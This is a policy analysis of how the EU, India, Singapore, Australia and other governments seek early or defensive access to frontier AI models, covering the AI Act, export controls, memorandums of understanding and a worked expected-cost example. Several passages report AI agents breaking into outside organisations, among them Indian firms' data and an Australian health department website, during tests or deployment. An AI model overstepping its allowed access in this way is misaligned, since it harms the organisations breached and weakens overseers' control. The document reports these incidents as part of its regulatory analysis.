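In May, Regnier had promised that the Commission would make sure it received Mythos "if needed" once its powers began. It first used those powers to send formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, dates the AI Office's first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, the day Virkkunen publicly confirmed them.

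One set of questions, on safety, covered how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators, and monitor models after launch. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Some news reports merged the two and described a safety inquiry into 30 companies.

The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblower reports and complaints, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By November the developers had answered the safety questions and the office was analysing their replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had attacked outside organisations during tests.

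Three days later, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the Commission could also open investigations.

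As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly demanded access to any model under Article 92. Officials checking compliance normally use Article 91 first, so four months without an inspection is not surprising. But the AI Office could have moved faster by citing systemic risk, and models that broke into real companies would have given it a strong reason to do so.

Officials are now considering a more ambitious kind of access called "embedded evaluation", in which independent specialists work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. On 27 November the AI Office announced a workshop on it for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists internal-only models, monitoring systems and incident records among the things the specialists might examine. Its questions include when a developer should be able to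 delay or redact the specialists' findings. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026).

An embedded evaluator could see a model months before launch, and the weights would not have to leave the developer's computers. The proposal would help with both the timing gap and the fear of theft. But it would probably need the developer's agreement, because the Act may not let the Commission require access that early.

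Martino Lena thinks access to models would not be enough on its own. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and the Act does not require them to disclose that these are decisions they made. She proposes a public classification that would show these choices and let regulators compare companies. This could help even a government without access, but it would depend on companies describing their work honestly.

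### What the law has added

Under the Act, the Commission has so far received information from developers but no models. Developers have answered its questions and must report serious incidents whether or not they trust the AI Office. UK AISI can't require answers or incident reports. Developers can also face fines for misleading the Commission, which gives officials some reason to rely on what they receive.

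The evidence that the Act secured ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is much weaker. Anthropic agreed to share the model about five weeks after the Commission's powers began, and the prospect of a formal demand may have encouraged it. But Anthropic had first offered access more than two months before those powers applied, and part of the delay came from Washington. OpenAI also made its offer in May, when it had no legal duty to share. Both companies may have made their offers because Europe is a large market and they wanted good relations with regulators, and India also has a large market but no equivalent law.

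UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before release, although it has no legal power to demand access. The EU has a legal power to inspect models under the Act, but it received Mythos 5 three months after release, through an agency that does not enforce the Act. Neither had Mythos 5.1 in September, when American organisations already did.

The Commission's strongest threat is to keep a model out of the European market, but this works only on a company that wants to sell there. A developer could respond to an unwelcome inspection by not releasing its most capable model in Europe and lose some sales. European banks and hospitals would then lose a tool for finding flaws in their software, while foreign attackers might eventually get something similar. The threat is more credible for an ordinary commercial model, because Europeans could buy a competitor's product and the developer would lose far more revenue.

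A demand for the weights could also put a developer in conflict with American law. If the US government issued another order like the one in June, which made no exception for regulators, a company could face a European fine for refusing access and American criminal penalties for granting it. Most American companies would probably obey the US order and contest the fine. The Commission could reduce the conflict by asking for API access instead or by sending its experts to the developer's premises, although the June order also covered those kinds of access.

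## India: what a large market bought

A great many Indians use American AI, though India has no testing institute with Britain's record and no law like the EU's AI Act. In 2026 Indian companies and ministers spent seven months seeking access to Claude Mythos. In early November, unnamed officials said that the national cyber agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), had received the model and would use it to look for software flaws, which is defensive-use access. India does not appear to have tested any frontier model before its release.

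### Users and revenue

OpenAI (2026) announced at an AI summit in Delhi that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026. India is also Anthropic's second-largest market by use, after the United States, with 5.8% of activity on Claude.ai, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, dates the 5.8% figure to 2025 and calls it a share of Anthropic's customer base. Share of use and share of customers are different measures, because some customers use Claude much more than others.

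None of these figures measures revenue. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, then its cheapest paid plan, so many of the 100 million may pay nothing. Business customers probably bring in much more revenue per user. In June, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest software exporter, announced it would roll out Claude assistants to 50,000 employees, according to HFS Research.

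Lakshmi T reports that Anthropic has also opened an office in Bengaluru, its second in Asia after Tokyo, and made three senior Indian hires in seven months. It evidently expects its Indian business to grow. If it fell out with the Indian government, it would risk those future sales as well as its current ones.

Microsoft and Google also recently invested more than $30 billion in Indian infrastructure over eight months, according to *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026). Data centres are hard to move, so Google, which also develops frontier models, has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the Indian government.

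### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It follows a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research institutes and private companies join a central hub and take on projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already working on AI safety, with tools and frameworks in development.

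*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article published in the Hindustan Times on 1 October, is much less favourable. The IT ministry advertised for a director only in May 2026, and the article says no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing models released to Indian users. Both accounts can be true if the institute's partners are doing research while the hub still lacks the staff to test a frontier model. As of early December, the institute does not appear to have evaluation access to any unreleased model.

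The Indian hub's network of partners could also make developers hesitate. A company that sends a model to UK AISI has to trust the security of only one organisation. If the Indian hub passed test work to a dozen universities and start-ups, the company would have to trust the security of each of them. The hub could avoid this by doing all pre-release testing itself and giving its partners only models that are already released.

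The article raises the concern that India will have to accept standards it had no part in writing. A working institute would help even without early access, because it could test public models in Indian languages and publish the results. UK AISI also tested public models, and a record of careful work on them would give developers some evidence of the Indian institute's skill.

### Requests and talks in April and May

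Indian companies asked for Mythos Preview within ten days of its announcement. The payment firms One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs pressed Anthropic for access so they could look for vulnerabilities in their own systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Nasscom, the trade body for India's software industry, asked to join Project Glasswing, also for defensive use, according to Kumar (2026), *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*.

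Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman compared the danger to a threat of war and told banks to strengthen their defences. She also confirmed publicly that the IT ministry was talking to the US administration, Anthropic and companies that already had the model. Mint, citing The Economic Times, reported that unnamed officials said the government wanted "equitable" access and did not want to favour some Indian companies over others.

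That aim was hard to reconcile with how Project Glasswing worked. Anthropic admitted organisations individually and checked each one's security, so India's banks would be treated equally only if Anthropic admitted all of them or none. Admitting them all would have added many recipients, some with much weaker security than others.

India also had its own secrets to protect. In May, officials were pressing Anthropic to host its Claude models in India, according to a Moneycontrol report summarised in Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026). They argued that banks, telecom companies and other critical services could not depend on AI running on foreign computers. Anthropic had given no assurance.

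Granting India's request would protect Indian data by running Mythos inside the country. Anthropic would have to put the model's weights on computers there, and sending weights abroad is the kind of transfer American export law covers most easily. A cloud company could keep the weights inaccessible to the Indian government, so local hosting would not amount to white-box access, but it would give Anthropic another site to protect. Lakshmi T reports that by August Anthropic was serving Indian customers from rented Amazon computers in India, but she does not mention Mythos among the models it ran there.

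Meanwhile, India tested some of its most important software against the kinds of attack Mythos might make possible. Infosys worked on flaws in Finacle, its widely used banking software, while CERT-In examined government login systems and Aadhaar, the national identity programme. Outlook Business attributes this account to unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

### Access in June and the cut-off

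On 3 June, NDTV Profit's *India Gets Access To Mythos AI Model As Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing* cited unnamed sources who said Indian organisations were part of the expansion. Three days later, Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* cited other unnamed sources who said there were fewer than ten, including both government agencies and private firms. Anthropic had not named India in its announcement and did not immediately answer a news agency's questions.

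The American order of 12 June came less than two weeks after the expansion and a day after the TCS deal. It did not name Mythos Preview, so in principle the Indian organisations could have kept using that model. Aryan (2026) reports in *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models* that Anthropic had extended access to CERT-In and three other government bodies, including the agency that protects critical infrastructure, and that the American restrictions then halted that access.

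This is hard to reconcile with November's reports that CERT-In had "recently" received access. The Indian Express article *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* says that in June the newspaper had described CERT-In only as a contender for a place. CERT-In was probably invited in June and lost its place before it could start, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did. It is unclear whether any private Indian firm kept access to Mythos Preview through the summer.

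Indian officials tried to prevent another cut-off. On 24 June S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, met Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, while both were attending a summit of Pax Silica. India had joined this American-led group on chips, minerals and AI in February. Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access* reports that Krishnan said afterwards that the Americans had assured India that access to technology, once granted, would not be cut off, but that India would have to see how this worked in practice.

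Helberg did not repeat the assurance in his published remarks. He promised only to continue a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models. Even as Krishnan described it, the assurance would protect only organisations that already had access, so it would not have helped CERT-In, which was still waiting.

### The IT secretary's account in July

Fable 5 returned to India on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Washington had kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) reports that at a press event on 13 July, Krishnan also called American export restrictions a hurdle.

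However, Commerce had already dropped the licence requirement, so the remaining obstacle was probably Anthropic's informal coordination with the US government. That was harder for India to deal with than a licence requirement, because an informal objection has no application form, deadline or appeal. Krishnan said access involved "a formal process" that the two sides were still negotiating.

While it waited, CERT-In set up what Krishnan called a "war room", where staff used other AI models to search code for flaws. He described the exercise as a dry run for Mythos. CERT-In had spent about six months building the testing platform and was already finding vulnerabilities in leading public sector companies, according to Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate*.

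Gupta quoted Krishnan as saying at a conference in early July that the substitute models were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Mint later quoted him as saying about 60%. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) instead reported from the conference that existing models could carry out 60 to 70% of the testing exercise, which is a claim about the amount of work rather than the quality of the model. Gupta's direct quotation is better evidence of what Krishnan said, but the reports do not explain how anyone measured the percentage.

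A single percentage can also be a misleading measure of hacking ability. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, the next best model completed about 73% as many steps as Mythos Preview on average, but it never reached the end. A model that is 70% as good might find most of the simple flaws in a bank's software but miss the combination of flaws that would let an attacker in.

The substitutes were still useful. Krishnan noted that many flaws go unfixed because organisations consider them low priority or too expensive to fix, and a weaker model can find plenty of those. CERT-In could also run open models on its own computers. Krishnan said the government would have to process sensitive material on its own premises, which it could not do with a model that stayed on Anthropic's servers.

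### CERT-In's access in November

On 3 November, IT ministry sources said that CERT-In had access to Mythos and would begin experimenting with it, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). They said the process would be slow because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". A senior official told The Indian Express that small experiments were already under way. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper. Neither report names its sources, but the access is probably real because two separate outlets reported it. Neither outlet specifies which version of Mythos CERT-In received.

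CERT-In was limiting its own use of the model. The official said the agency was using small datasets in controlled environments because it did not want to expose large amounts of government and infrastructure data to a system on someone else's servers. To find a flaw in a power company's software, Mythos has to read the software, and its answer describes how to attack that software, so Anthropic's logs could contain a list of weaknesses in Indian systems.

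Indian officials had a specific reason to worry about where such a list might go. The Indian Express also cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos for offensive operations. The report mentioned China and Iran as possible targets. Nothing suggests that Anthropic would pass Indian data to the NSA, but a cyber agency has to consider what a foreign company could be forced to hand over, as well as what the company intends to do.

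CERT-In can therefore use Mythos most freely on the least sensitive systems, and will probably have to rely on models it can run itself for the most sensitive ones. Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी*, a Hindi-language report, says the agency was also testing other models with 80 to 85% of Mythos's capability. If that figure and Krishnan's are comparable, the substitutes had improved considerably since July.

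### Did the market win the access?

Some Indian writers think India's market gives it power over AI companies. Chaudhuri, a vice president at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that the Indian government will make market access harder for companies expanding in India if Indians cannot use their best models. NatStrat, another Indian think tank, says India can demand responsible behaviour from AI companies because it supplies them with customers, talent and data.

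The June expansion is poor evidence for this view. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) notes that the countries reported to have received places included New Zealand and Belgium, both far smaller markets than India. Belgium probably received its place because it is home to Swift and Euroclear, which banks around the world depend on. Brazil and Indonesia each have more than 200 million people, but neither was among the 14 countries named in the press. That list was incomplete, so they may have had places too.

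India's cyber agency then waited five months after the expansion for access, nearly two months longer than the EU's agency. Britain, with about a twentieth of India's population, had Mythos Preview for safety testing in April. If the number of users determined access, India should have been among the first to get both kinds of access.

But without its large market, India might have joined in a later round or not at all. Chaudhuri predicted in May that American treaty allies would come first, because they already have procedures for handling controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally, and he recalls how much effort it took to get waivers for jet engines and drones. Yet Indian organisations reportedly joined in the same round as those in Japan, Germany and France.

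India's size could also have mattered for reasons that had little to do with sales. Anthropic said that a successful attack on some of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. India has 1.4 billion people, and an attack on its banks, phone companies or public services could affect well over that number. Anthropic might have admitted them for the same reason it admitted Swift.

The November access has several possible explanations too. Washington had dropped its objection to British testing three weeks earlier and may have become more relaxed about foreign access generally. CERT-In had also recently disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' sensitive data, and The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. That could have made Anthropic more willing to help, though the reports do not connect the two events.

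A large market also gives India less leverage when Washington is the obstacle, because Anthropic loses money if India turns to its competitors and the Commerce Department does not. The US government does want Indians to use American AI instead of Chinese AI, and Chaudhuri sees this as central to its policy. Yet it cut India off in June, four months after India joined Pax Silica.

### When a threat is believable

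India could threaten to restrict a company's business there if the company refused to give it access to unreleased models. The threat would work only if the company believed it. India has closed its market to large foreign companies before. In 2020, after a deadly clash on the Chinese border, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, although TikTok had roughly 200 million Indian users. But that ban was easier to impose because Indians could switch to YouTube or Instagram, and public anger at China made it popular.

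The government was much less firm with AI. On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indians AI models that were unreliable or still under test. Technology founders and investors protested that it would hold back Indian companies. Within days, the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels on unreliable models.

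A developer that remembered those two weeks would doubt a threat to block its models. But the advisory is an imperfect test of such a threat. Its legal force was uncertain, and the ministry was worried about biased answers and misinformation, not bargaining for early access. It also came before models could break into computer networks by themselves, and a government that thought its banks were in danger might accept more complaints from start-ups.

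The government is now considering stronger rules. In December 2025 Krishnan said it was not planning an AI law, but on 23 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for one (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*). Unnamed officials told NDTV that the options included vetting the most capable models before release (*India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*).

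A vetting law would help India more than a general threat, because a developer would have to satisfy the government before selling its model there. But India would need people able to do the vetting, and its safety institute is not ready. The law would also have little effect on a developer that kept its model out of India, a problem the EU also has. The ministry sounds cautious about strict rules. Its sources told the Press Trust of India in November that such rules from the ministry would affect every sector, and that they preferred tighter rules only for critical sectors. Vaishnaw has said that the government's bias is towards innovation.

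India's alternatives to American models also affect whether a threat is believable. Chaudhuri thinks using Chinese proprietary models for cyber defence would be close to reckless, given India's border dispute with China. Open Chinese models are easier to accept because Indian companies can run them on their own computers. Gupta reports that firms were increasingly evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen after the June cut-off, and experts told him that firms that switched would not quickly return. Anthropic could therefore lose Indian customers through unreliable access even if the government never threatened the company.

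### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that India asks a developer for access and hints that it might restrict the company's products if it refuses. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that refusing will cost it $1 billion in Indian revenue. The expected cost of refusing is the probability multiplied by the loss:

0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

All the figures in this example are invented. For scale, $1 billion is $10 a year from each of 100 million users.

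The developer then compares this $50 million with the expected cost of a leak, which depends on what India has asked for.

| India asks for | Chance of a leak | Cost of a leak | Expected cost of agreeing | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | 1% | $20 billion | $200 million | Refuse |
| API access | 1% | $500 million | $5 million | Agree |

To get the weights, India would have to convince the developer that the chance of losing the market was above 20%, four times the original figure. Alternatively, it could reduce the chance of a leak to below 0.25%, which would bring the expected cost under $50 million. Better security could therefore help India as much as a far stronger threat, without putting Indian customers at risk.

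A very weak threat is enough to get API access, because the developer should agree as long as it thinks refusal carries more than a 0.5% chance of losing the $1 billion. If a company refuses API access to a country as large as India, the reason is probably a factor outside this calculation.

The sum's most important omission is the American government. In June 2026, a developer that gave India access to Mythos 5 without a licence risked criminal penalties, which no amount of Indian revenue would offset. The sum also leaves out how other governments would respond. If the developer agreed to India's request, Brazil and Indonesia might ask for the same, and each would add its own risk of a leak.

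Other omissions make agreeing look better or worse than it is. The developer's $500 million excludes the losses of hospitals or banks that criminals attack with a leaked jailbreak. Expected cost is also the same for a 1% chance of losing $20 billion as for a certain loss of $200 million, but a company that could not survive the larger loss would pay much more than $200 million to avoid that risk. The estimate also omits a benefit to the developer, since skilled testers might find flaws it missed, which could be worth more to it than the $5 million risk.

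The 5% also reflects the developer's guess about Indian politics. Restricting Claude would take a tool away from the 50,000 TCS employees due to receive it and from many of the companies that protested in 2024. A developer that expected those companies to protest again would put the chance well below 5%.

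## Singapore, Japan and others: what a memorandum promises

Singapore has about six million people and can't offer a developer a market like India's, but it has an AI safety institute, a government that already uses Claude widely, and a sovereign wealth fund, GIC, that is a major investor in Anthropic. In October 2026, Singapore signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on AI safety and model evaluation. Anthropic said at the launch that the agreement gave Singapore no priority access to unreleased models.

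### Singapore's memorandum with Anthropic

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the memorandum with Chng Kai Fong, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). According to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*, they signed on 13 October, during a cybersecurity conference. The minister, Josephine Teo, and Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, Michael Sellitto, witnessed the signing. Anthropic announced the agreement the next day, when it opened its Singapore office.

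The main safety provision is for "technical exchanges" with Singapore's safety, security and assurance institutions. The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety* lists model evaluation, testing standards and incident response as the topics. Anthropic also plans to share research and data with the government and advise it as it develops AI rules.

A technical exchange could be anything from a meeting to a joint test. Singapore's exchanges may resemble its earlier work with Anthropic, and such work doesn't require an unreleased model. Anthropic joined a Singaporean testing scheme in 2023, and a later project tested its models for weaknesses in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. In the week of the signing, Anthropic and Singapore's AI Safety Institute trained government and civil society experts to evaluate models, according to The Business Times'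 *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*.

Sellitto told a press conference that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased Anthropic models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*). The agreement covers testing, so the institute can expect to evaluate Anthropic's models, but it has no claim to do so early. Anthropic could still offer it an unreleased model for a particular test. Mann hinted at this when he said at a launch event that safety institutes help people understand new models "as they're being developed". But he was speaking generally, and Sellitto's statement was more specific.

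Press accounts of the signing mention no terms on confidentiality or liability, so it is unclear whether the memorandum has any, or what testers may publish. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report from the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over what reviewers could disclose. If they get it, Singapore's institute might not be allowed to share its test findings with neighbouring countries.

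Singapore would have a strong claim to early access if access depended on investment or use. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and the company's own index ranks Singapore second among 121 countries for use of Claude relative to population.

Singapore's role as a business hub could make American officials more cautious about sending unreleased models there. Constantin also cites reporting that OpenAI and Google sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered arms of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American export controls did not restrict Singapore, and Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from its frontier models. Nothing connects these sales to the terms of the memorandum.

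Mann also said that Anthropic was working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, but he gave no date. He presumably meant running them on computers there, as Indian officials had asked Anthropic to do in India. Local hosting might suit banks that have to keep their data in Singapore, but it would not let the safety institute see a model any sooner.

Singapore signed agreements with other developers earlier in the year. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million under a memorandum that, according to MDDI, aimed to advance applied AI, build talent and make AI widely accessible. A June agreement between Microsoft and Singapore's media and technology regulator dealt more directly with AI safety and security.

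### Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada

Australia's agreement is the best guide to what these memorandums contain, because the government published the full text. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Dario Amodei signed the *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) on 1 April. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. It contains nothing about unreleased models, secrecy or liability. It has no legal effect and commits neither side to any future arrangement.

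According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic said it would share its findings on new models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations, but the agreement's text does not mention joint evaluations. The article also likens the agreement to Anthropic's arrangements with the American and British institutes. This comparison could mislead readers because those institutes have tested unreleased models.

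The details may be in other documents. *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), a briefing for ministers, says the memorandum will work like a "head agreement", an outline that later agreements fill in, and that departments might negotiate detailed work on AI safety with Anthropic. In a later release under Australia's freedom-of-information law, the department withheld the entire contents of a document called "Anthropic AI MOU – Engagement Architecture" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), so the public can't tell whether the two sides planned any access to models.

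The department released the agenda for a technical safety discussion with Anthropic. The meeting was to last an hour, with 15 minutes on how Anthropic tests and monitors its models and another 15 on reporting to governments, including in a crisis. The department withheld the subject of a third 15-minute item. Such a discussion could teach officials a good deal about Anthropic's methods, but it falls well short of testing the models.

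Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six days after signing the Australian memorandum and did not send the model to Australia for safety testing. Australia's institute may not have been able to test it anyway. In late May, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established".

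Japan's institute had an older agreement, but it did not get Mythos Preview for testing in April either. The Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 (Werner, 2025, *Anthropic Expands Global Public-Sector Footprint With Japan AI Safety Agreement*). Anthropic said they would work together on evaluation methods and monitor emerging trends.

South Korea's memorandum is more specific about the tests. *Anthropic opens Seoul office with South Korea deals* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the country's science ministry and Anthropic plan Korean-language safety evaluations with the Korea AI Safety Institute. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity* adds that the ministry and Anthropic will share information on cyber threats. Korean specialists may find failures that English-speaking testers miss, so Anthropic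 has a reason to want their help. Such tests could still be useful after a model's release.

The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) covers joint research, staff exchanges, and information on testing methods, tools and evaluations. No developer signed it, so it can't commit one to supplying a model.

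| Country | Other party and date | Safety work covered | Early access to models | Reported test of an unreleased model under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Anthropic, October 2026 | Exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response | No priority access, according to Anthropic | None |
| Japan | Anthropic, October 2025 | Evaluation methods and emerging trends | Not mentioned in Anthropic's account | None |
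| South Korea | Anthropic, June 2026 | Korean-language evaluations and information on cyber threats | Not mentioned in press summaries | None |
| Australia | Anthropic, April 2026 | Exchanges on capabilities and risks | Absent, though the parties may make separate arrangements | None |
| Canada | Australian government, March 2026 | Joint research and information on methods, tools and evaluations | Absent | None |

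### What a non-binding memorandum leaves out

Australia's agreement with Canada is more detailed about secrecy than its agreement with Anthropic, but a developer would still find it weak. Suppose a company lets the Canadian institute test an unreleased model, and the institute wants to share the results with Australia. The memorandum does not authorise sending anything that either government has classified. If the results are unclassified, the institute can send them, and Australia "is expected to" keep them confidential, subject to its own laws.

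A journalist might then ask the Australian government for the results. If officials decided to release them, they would try to give Canada reasonable notice and would tell the journalist that the material was confidential. The memorandum does not require them to tell the developer. If someone leaked the results, the two governments would consult each other, and neither could take the dispute to court. Although the developer would have the most to lose, the memorandum would give it no rights.

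The memorandum also has no rules on which computers may hold the results, who may read them or when the recipient must delete them. A government and a developer could put such rules in a separate contract with penalties for a breach. The Australia–Canada memorandum suggests non-disclosure agreements for intellectual property questions. But a court can't make a leaked jailbreak secret again, and a company may hesitate to sue a government that regulates it.

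Australia's memorandum has no secrecy clause, but ordinary law offers some protection. When the Australian department released its papers on Anthropic, it used the country's freedom-of-information statute to withhold some passages because a company had supplied them in confidence and others because disclosure could reduce their commercial value. These protections apply to requests for documents and would not prevent theft.

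The US government is not a party to any of these agreements, but it can stop a developer from carrying them out. Anthropic (2026) published details of South Korea's memorandum on 18 June, six days after the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the newest Claude models. The Korean institute had just agreed to evaluate Claude but could not use either model.

Japan's experience with defensive-use access is similar. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on a visit in May that Japan's government and financial institutions would get Mythos within two weeks. Anthropic included them in its expansion on 2 June, about a week later than he had promised. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) quotes the finance minister, Satsuki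 Katayama, as saying that Japan was "very grateful". A US cabinet member had told Japan when it would receive a private company's product, and the reports do not mention the Japanese institute's memorandum with Anthropic, which was then seven months old.

Still, a non-binding agreement can produce early access. Britain's arrangements with developers are also voluntary, and UK AISI has tested many unreleased models under them. A memorandum can put the right people in touch and make a later contract easier to negotiate, but it gives a developer little reason to trust an institute it doesn't already trust.

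Governments also have little recourse if a developer is slow to help. Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said his country and many others wanted "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. Sellitto promised to share information "as quickly as we responsibly can". No binding agreement sets a deadline, so Anthropic decides how quickly to share it.

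An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website on 18 June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic did not help because it placed no duties on OpenAI.

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, says that frontier companies operating in Australia would have to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce the rules with technical help from the safety institute. The government has not published a bill or a start date, and the announcement does not settle whether evaluators could see a model before release. If the law covers only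 models on sale in Australia, it will have the same gap as the EU's AI Act.

### What the safety institutes test together

Governments can also cooperate through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. When it first met, in November 2024, its members were the European Union and nine countries, including Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Kenya.

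For the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They looked at its general knowledge, its multilingual ability, and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. The next exercise tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. All three models had publicly available weights, so the institutes could download them without asking a developer for early access. A later exercise on AI agents also used some closed models.

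Using public models made sense because the institutes mainly wanted to compare methods. When two institutes test the same model and get different scores, they can look for the cause in a translation, a software setting or the way they graded the answers. They can also publish everything without revealing a company's secrets. But a new institute could not use the exercises to show a developer that it could keep an unreleased model secure.

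The network's members share methods and results on public models in their published exercises. Individual institutes have also shared results on unreleased models with each other, as when UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and sent its findings to the US institute. Australia's memorandum with Britain might allow something similar, because it covers information on emerging capabilities and risks as well as good testing practice. But UK AISI would have to respect any confidentiality terms it had agreed with the developer, so Australia might receive a general warning about a new model without the test results behind it.

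### Countries with neither a large market nor a testing institute

Anthropic's agreements with governments in the region have so far followed its decisions to open offices there. It signed with Japan, South Korea and Singapore when it opened offices in those countries, and with Australia three weeks after announcing one in Sydney. The Business Times reports that the company does not currently plan to open an office like Singapore's elsewhere in South-East Asia and will use its sales and customer teams to reach the rest of the region. If the pattern holds, the governments of Cambodia and Laos, for example, are unlikely to get even a non-binding agreement soon.

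Smaller countries can benefit from tests run by others. Singapore's work in Malay and Tamil could help Malaysia and Sri Lanka if its institute can publish it, but it would do little for speakers of Khmer or Lao. Kenya gains more from its place in the network, because its own specialists took part in the multilingual exercise, which included Kiswahili. A country can build similar skills by testing open models, which doesn't require a developer's permission or involve holding any company's secrets.

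Governments may find it easier to get access to models for defensive use than for evaluation. Koh reports Sellitto as saying that any organisation can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. But applicants aren't guaranteed a place, and a small agency with few security staff may struggle to satisfy a developer that it can protect the model and keep the flaws it finds confidential.

Quick warnings would be more practical for many of these countries. A developer could tell a small cyber agency which software had a dangerous flaw without giving it a model to protect, and the agency could start installing updates that day. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has gone further and called for an independent global body to govern AI. Such a body could test models for countries without an institute, and a developer would have to trust one organisation instead of dozens. It would still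 need the US government's consent to test an American model before release.

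## Clearances, security agreements and secure test sites

Any national institute that wants early access to AI models needs rules for protecting them, and a global testing body would too. The memorandums that Singapore, Australia and others have signed contain few such rules. A clearance arrangement would supply them. The government would show it could keep a model secure, and the developer would agree in advance what the government's testers could do with it. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published a complete arrangement like this with an AI developer, but defence ministries and software companies have used most of its parts for decades.

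### What the arrangement would contain

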